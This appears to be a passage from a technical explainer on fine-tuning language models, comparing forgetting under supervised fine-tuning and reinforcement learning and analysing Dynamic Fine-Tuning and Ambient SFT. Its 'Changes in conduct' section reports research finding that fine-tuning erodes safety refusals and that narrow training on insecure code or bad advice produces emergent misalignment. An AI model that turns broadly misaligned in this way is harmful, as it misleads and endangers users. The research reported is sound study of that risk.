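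Researchers still disagree about how far better settings can close the gap. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short on the new task even after more epochs. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than people think. It notes that some earlier studies used one fixed training recipe or chose the learning rate only by the new task's score, and cites evidence that lower rates can preserve old skills with comparable gains. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also attributes forgetting partly to how training proceeds, not only to how much a network can hold. The large drops in the table above are therefore poor estimates of how much a model must lose when it is fine-tuned carefully.

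### Two directions of divergence

Much of the explanation for RL's advantage relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

It is zero when the two are the same, and swapping P and Q usually changes the result. Suppose the target P has two peaks, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three possible answers. The table compares it with two candidate models:

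| Model Q | Forward, KL(P ‖ Q) | Reverse, KL(Q ‖ P) |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| One peak: 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The forward direction averages over the target's answers, so it penalises missing a peak heavily and favours the even spread. The reverse direction favours the single peak because it averages over the model's own answers and mainly penalises those that the target rarely gives.

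Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward direction, because the cross-entropy loss equals KL(target ‖ model) plus a constant. RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in InstructGPT, minimises the reverse direction. Its target gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

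RL can preserve old peaks better than supervised fine-tuning does, although this argument might suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues showed why with a simulation in which one bell curve represented old skills and another represented the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and the reverse direction (RL) forgot slightly more. They then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old skills and one some way from the new task. The reverse direction moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost untouched. The forward direction (supervised fine-tuning), trained only on examples of the new task, also took probability away from the old peak.

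A language model can already do many different things, so the version with two curves is probably the better comparison. Even in that version, reverse training began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for bell curves of equal width. Forward training on new data alone eventually reduces the weight of the old curve to zero, whereas reverse training keeps it.

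### Why a model's own answers keep it close

RL trains on on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it currently is. Suppose any even digit is a right answer, and the starting model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2 and odd digits the remaining 0.2. If training reinforces the right answers among the model's own samples, the probabilities move towards 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". The divergence from the starting model, KL(new ‖ start), is then

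ln(1 / 0.8) = 0.22

which is the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Demonstrations that always answer "8" also produce a model that is always right, but with a divergence of ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL of this kind ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. They also tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise clothes. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Its divergence from the starting network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed.

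The relationship was weaker in their language models, at 71%, and weaker still in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where divergence and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52. In one of those experiments, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Distance from the starting model is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't determine what a model will forget.

### Separating the data from the objective

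RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in more than the source of its answers. It also learns from wrong answers, and often includes a penalty for leaving the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues separated two of these differences by comparing four methods on science questions:

| Method | Source of answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
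| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed dataset | No | High |
| SimPO | Fixed dataset | Yes | High |

The second method is effectively supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, newly sampled throughout training. It behaved much like GRPO, so training on the model's own samples mattered more than using wrong answers. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL.

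Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still led to severe forgetting. When the researchers instead sampled new answers at the start of each epoch, the model matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new task with little or no forgetting.

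Another explanation, from Lai and colleagues, is that GRPO skips problems the model always or never solves, so it makes fewer changes that could interfere with old skills. They did not measure this interference directly. 1–0 Reinforce provides some evidence that selective updates are not the main cause, because it forgets little even though it still trains on problems where every answer is right.

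Even correct demonstrations contain choices unrelated to the task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple classifier to show that fitting the style of correct answers can shift the boundary between right and wrong ones, and so disturb earlier predictions.

### Old data and the model's own words

A common remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. In a test with three tasks, Lai and colleagues found that 25% replay reduced the average drop in score on earlier tasks from 4.4 points to 2.8, compared with a drop of 0.4 for GRPO. Replay also lowered the average final score from 70.5% to 69.9%. It needs suitable old data, which developers who start from someone else's model may not have.

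Self-distillation uses the model's own predictions instead. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one epoch on known facts, saved a copy, and then added a term to the loss:

L = L_SFT + KL(saved copy ‖ current model)

They also adjusted the sharpness of the probabilities in the second term. The loss of known facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Methods that restrict the weights, including LoRA, did much worse. The difference makes sense if keeping known facts depends on limiting changes to the model's answers rather than its weights, since a small change to the weights can alter an answer and a large one may not.

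When the new facts are unimportant, a simpler solution is to train only the attention layers. This taught the model the question format but just 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on held-out known facts stayed at 93%.

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that LIMA outperformed. Factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below the best reached in any run with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. Another language model rated the answers, preferring 50.5% of those from ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% from self-distillation and 47.2% from attention-only training. The fine-tuned model had only 1.5 billion weights.

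*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning written demonstrations into on-policy data. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question, a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. The other copy, the student, receives only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

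On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with a demonstration in the prompt, as expected, since the demonstration contains the answer. More usefully, the model with the demonstration in its prompt, which serves as the teacher, stayed closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When the researchers trained a model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with this method but lost much of them with ordinary fine-tuning.

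Having the model rewrite the demonstrations once, before training, takes less compute but is less effective. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a fixed set of answers from such a teacher learned less about programming and forgot more than one trained on answers generated during training. Chen and colleagues also got poor results from answers sampled only at the start.

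### Changes in conduct

Models can also lose the ability, learned in training, to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened the safety training of chat models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. A developer who fine-tunes a model only to make it a better customer-service assistant may therefore need to test its refusals again. Training on the long mathematics traces in the study by Ren and colleagues had a similar effect on base models.

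Narrow training can also change behaviour far beyond its subject. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models could become broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. This effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from a loss of refusals because the models may still refuse direct requests for something harmful.

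Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which makes only a small, simple change to the weights, was enough to cause it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for causes in the model as well as the data. The model's internal response to a test question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Narrow training also shifted these responses in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions, which may be how the effect spreads. The team tried different learning-rate schedules but found none that fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model clearly better aligned. Soligo and colleagues (2026)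 instead added a KL-divergence term to the loss to find a way to learn the narrow task without the broader change.

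## Dynamic Fine-Tuning: is the loss itself at fault?

In the card game and in mathematics, better training data overcame much of what had looked like a limit of supervised fine-tuning, even with the same cross-entropy loss. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss is also flawed, and that this helps explain why supervised fine-tuning generalises less well than reinforcement learning (RL). The paper's remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), changes one line of code.

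### Fine-tuning written as reinforcement learning

Let r(x, y) be the reward that RL gives an answer y to a prompt x. The policy gradient is the change in the weights that raises the average reward J fastest:

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is the average over answers sampled from the model.

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed training answer, y\*, and the gradient of its loss is

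∇L = −∇ log p(y\* | x)

To compare the two, first write this as a sum over all possible answers. The indicator 1[y = y\*] is 1 for the training answer and 0 for every other:

∇L = −Σ_y 1[y = y\*] ∇ log p(y | x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y | x) changes nothing:

∇L = −Σ_y p(y | x) × (1[y = y\*] / p(y | x)) × ∇ log p(y | x)

A sum weighted by the model's probabilities is an average over the model's own answers, so

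∇L = −E[(1[y = y\*] / p(y | x)) ∇ log p(y | x)]

This is a policy gradient, apart from the minus sign, which is there because training lowers a loss but raises a reward. The reward is 1/p for reproducing the training answer exactly, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, and zero for anything else, including a correct answer worded differently. The reward is therefore 2 when p is 0.5 and 100 when p is 0.01. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards for unlikely answers make training unstable and lead the model to overfit those answers.

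The algebra is correct, but it exaggerates the problem. A model would sample an answer with a probability of 0.01 only once in a hundred attempts, so a reward of 100 averages out to 1, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't sample at all. For a single token, the gradient on the correct logit is never larger than 1. Improbable tokens still dominate, and the gradient is about twice as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one at 0.5.

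### Multiplying by the probability

DFT cancels the factor 1/p by multiplying the loss by p. This doesn't work for a whole answer, because its probability is too small. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about two in ten billion, and the loss would practically vanish. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply token by token:

L_DFT = −Σₜ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability of the t-th correct token and sg, for "stop gradient", means that the program treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without this, any token with a probability below about 0.37 could reduce its loss by becoming even less probable, since −p log p falls to zero as p does.

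The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so multiplying by p leaves just the gradient of p. DFT therefore raises the sum of the correct tokens' probabilities, while cross-entropy raises the sum of their logarithms. The size of the gradient on the correct token's logit changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p):

| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
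| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The two losses are almost the same for tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability. With DFT, very unlikely tokens have little effect on training, and tokens with a probability near 0.5 have the largest effect.

DFT also makes the model more confident. In the first section's example, where seven in ten training answers begin with "Yes", cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.7, but the sum of the correct tokens' probabilities, which DFT maximises, is highest when the model gives it a probability of 1. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their trained models, where DFT pushed many tokens towards very high probabilities and others towards very low ones. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the"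 and "let".

### Gains on competition mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection. They tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500 and AIME 2024, with 16 answers to each problem. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
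| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On the harder tests, training with cross-entropy sometimes lowered a model's score, while DFT raised it. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 15.88% to 12.63% with cross-entropy and rose to 27.08% with DFT. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 6.68% to 2.48% with cross-entropy and rose to 8.56% with DFT, a gain of only about nine correct answers out of 480.

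DFT also helped with programming. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% on HumanEval, a programming test. Training it on 10,000 general-purpose answers lowered that score to 54.9% with cross-entropy but raised it to 67.7% with DFT.

A badly chosen learning rate for cross-entropy probably doesn't explain why DFT does better. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) objects that it is unfair to compare losses that weight tokens differently at one fixed learning rate, but Wu and colleagues tried four rates on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and DFT beat cross-entropy at each.

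The results support the method better than they support its policy-gradient explanation. When Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by the probability of the whole answer, as the derivation suggests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.75%, slightly below its score before training. Only the token-by-token version worked well. DFT's resemblance to RL is also limited, because RL on mathematics usually rewards any solution with the right final answer, while DFT still trains the model towards one particular text.

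Part of the gain may come from the model's extra confidence. Wu and colleagues generated the test answers by sampling from the model's probabilities, so a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes produce a bad token even when its most probable token is right. Always taking the most probable token would remove this disadvantage. The GSM8K experiments also showed that a more confident model can do better when given one guess per problem but worse when given a hundred.

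### When cross-entropy wins

A token can be improbable because it is an arbitrary choice of words, because it is a mistake, or because the model hasn't learned it yet. DFT gives less weight to all three. Wu and colleagues found that this hurt performance on Natural Questions, the test of facts from Wikipedia. Cross-entropy raised the score from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They concluded that ordinary fine-tuning remains better for teaching facts.

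Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, looked for a general rule. They used a family of losses for the probability p of the correct token:

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches zero, the loss becomes −log p, which is cross-entropy. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The size of the gradient on the correct logit is p^α (1 − p), so a larger α gives less weight to improbable tokens.

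They judged how much a model already knew about a task by the average probability it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. This was around 0.8 for mathematics and between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical questions. It was between 0.01 and 0.07 for puzzles in which the model has to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The table gives some of their scores, in percent:

| Task | Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | 1 − p |
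|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Seven languages with little training text | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Cross-entropy performed clearly better on tasks where the model had little prior knowledge. With a loss that multiplies the gradient by 0.07 or less, the model can barely start learning the puzzles. Li and colleagues also proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that at the start of training the loss 1 − p improves accuracy faster than cross-entropy if the model is already good, and more slowly if the model's predictions are uniform.

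Some of the difference between mathematics and medicine in the table may come from how the answers were generated. Li and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers, as Wu and colleagues did, but always took the most probable token for medicine and the puzzles. Sampling favors the more confident model, so its confidence gave it an advantage only in mathematics. This does not explain the score of zero on the puzzles.

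A test with a single dataset is better evidence. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the same 140,000 instructions and had a language model compare the answers. Answers from the model trained with 1 − p won 41.0% of the comparisons at 3 billion weights, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion, after a correction for length. But the learning rate for the smallest model was 50 times that for the largest, so the increase may not be due to size alone.

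Li and colleagues also found that a cruder change works about as well as DFT in mathematics. They kept cross-entropy but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. With this cut-off, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.04%, against 32.75% for 1 − p, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.16%, against 36.51%. In another experiment on the smaller model, training only on the 10% of tokens to which it already assigned the highest probability gave the best results. A model can't learn much new mathematics from tokens it already predicts with near certainty, so the gain must come largely from using existing skills more reliably and from avoiding whatever harm the improbable tokens caused.

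### Correcting the loss or correcting the data

Those improbable tokens may simply have been bad training data. Ren and colleagues point out that the solutions Wu and colleagues used were of uneven quality. Those solutions came from NuminaMath, as did the human solutions that did so much harm in Ren and colleagues' own study. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that DFT may work by not fitting noisy demonstrations.

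Their other experiments make it possible to check how much this explains. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 15.92% before training:

| Training solutions | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-CoT | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Verified traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 29.16 | 38.19 |
| The model's own correct answers | 23.97 | 35.43 |

Better data alone raised the score by about 11 points and the new loss alone by about 14. Together they added 20, not the full 25, so they partly fix the same problem. The runs on R1's traces also lasted three epochs, which may have helped raise their scores. DFT still led by nine points on the verified traces, so the uneven quality of NuminaMath can't be the whole explanation.

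When trained on the model's own answers, DFT even beat GRPO, which scored 32.00%. An answer with a correct final result can still contain bad tokens. Because the model sampled these answers, they include some unlikely tokens chosen by chance, and cross-entropy trains hardest on those.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of noise on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the original labels, cross-entropy beat 1 − p by 95.0% to 93.4% on Qwen2.5-14B, although the model already answered over 80% correctly. After they corrupted some of the labels, accuracy with cross-entropy fell to 27.0%, while accuracy with 1 − p was still 91.6%. Discounting improbable answers can therefore protect a capable model from wrong labels. The drop with cross-entropy is oddly large, though. If only a few labels are wrong, cross-entropy is still lowest when the model favours the right answers,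 so the training run may have failed in some other way.

The amount of data also matters. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by solution length. Removing the longest tenth of the examples helped when the training set was small but hurt when it was large. They describe DFT as implicitly selecting data by difficulty. If the same rule holds for tokens, DFT should help most when there are too few examples to learn the hard parts.

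Cross-entropy is a poor loss for fine-tuning when a capable model trains on solutions full of arbitrary or mistaken tokens, but a good one when the improbable tokens are what the model needs to learn, so the evidence doesn't show that it is wrong in general. Cross-entropy and the Dynamic Fine-Tuning loss both depend only on the token's probability, so neither can distinguish a mistake from a new fact.

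### Weights that change during training

Another weakness of DFT is that its multipliers depend on the model being trained. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 gets a large update and becomes more probable, so the model keeps learning from it. One that starts at 0.01 gets almost no update, and even less if training on other examples makes it less probable. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that this feedback makes training unstable and concentrates it on a shrinking part of the data. Its remedy, as *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) describes it, keeps DFT's multipliers and adds a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the base model.

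*PriFT* (2026) takes the multipliers from a frozen copy of the pretrained model instead, so they stay fixed. Its measurements show that DFT moves the model's predictions further from the pretrained ones than cross-entropy does. This can happen even though DFT relies on the model's existing predictions, because making existing preferences more extreme also changes the predictions.

### Ambient SFT: staying close at high temperature

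Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, leave the cross-entropy loss intact and add a second term. Their method, Ambient SFT, relies on temperature, a number T that divides the logits before the softmax:

p_T(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order. For the four logits in the first section's example, the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 become 0.33, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.17 at T = 2.5.

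For each token, the new loss is

L = −log p(yₜ) + λ KL(base model at T ‖ current model at T)

where λ sets the weight of the second term and the base model stays frozen. The high temperature makes this a loose constraint. Suppose the base model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and fine-tuning reverses them. At T = 1, the divergence is 1.76. At T = 2.5, the two models' probabilities are 0.71 and 0.29, in opposite orders, and the divergence is only 0.36. In general it is at most

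Δ² / (8T²)

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest change in any token's logit. At a very high temperature the term disappears and leaves ordinary fine-tuning. At T = 1 it is an ordinary penalty for leaving the base model. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar term to protect known facts, but with a copy of the model saved after one epoch.

DFT reduces the weight of improbable training tokens in the loss. Ambient SFT keeps their full weight, so the model can still learn from them, and adds an opposing term that covers the entire vocabulary. This term can therefore preserve the base model's relative probabilities among tokens that never appear in the training answers.

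In practice, Daras and colleagues used the second term on a random quarter of the training steps and cross-entropy on the rest, which made training about 10% slower. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 21,000 instructions. These are the results for the smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, in percent:

| Test | Before training | Cross-entropy | Ambient SFT | Ambient SFT, a temperature for each data source |
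|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 33.8 | 24.3 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| GSM8K | 53.5 | 61.0 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 78.4 | 68.0 | 83.7 | 83.1 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 61.9 | 64.9 | 64.5 |
| PopQA (facts) | 13.9 | 12.2 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| TriviaQA | 45.6 | 36.3 | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 37.9 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 58.2 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 54.2 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 53.2 |

The average relative gain over cross-entropy was 20.3% with one temperature and 21.1% with separate temperatures. Much of this gain comes from avoiding the damage done by cross-entropy fine-tuning, since the model before training was already 9.0% ahead of the fine-tuned one by the same measure. MATH contributed 8.5 of the 21.1 percentage points. With one temperature, the three larger models gained between 8.0% and 10.2%.

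The exception was instruction following, where Ambient SFT with a single temperature scored lower on IFEval than cross-entropy for every Qwen3 model but the largest, where they tied. The training data came from 21 sources, some much more familiar to the base model than others, and setting a separate temperature for each source closed most or all of the gap.

Simpler ways of staying near the base model gave most of the same benefit. On the 1.7-billion-weight model, a penalty at T = 1 gained 17.0% over cross-entropy, and a penalty on changes to the weights gained 15.3%. The comparison did not include DFT.

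The high temperature mattered more when the model had to change a lot. Daras and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on about 22,000 reasoning traces. Cross-entropy raised its AIME 2024 score from 10.6% to 39.8%, and Ambient SFT raised it to 44.5%. Across six tests, Ambient SFT had an average relative gain of 3.5% over cross-entropy. The penalty at T = 1 was 7.3% worse than cross-entropy on average, and the penalty on the weights was 37.1% worse, leaving the model about where it had started.
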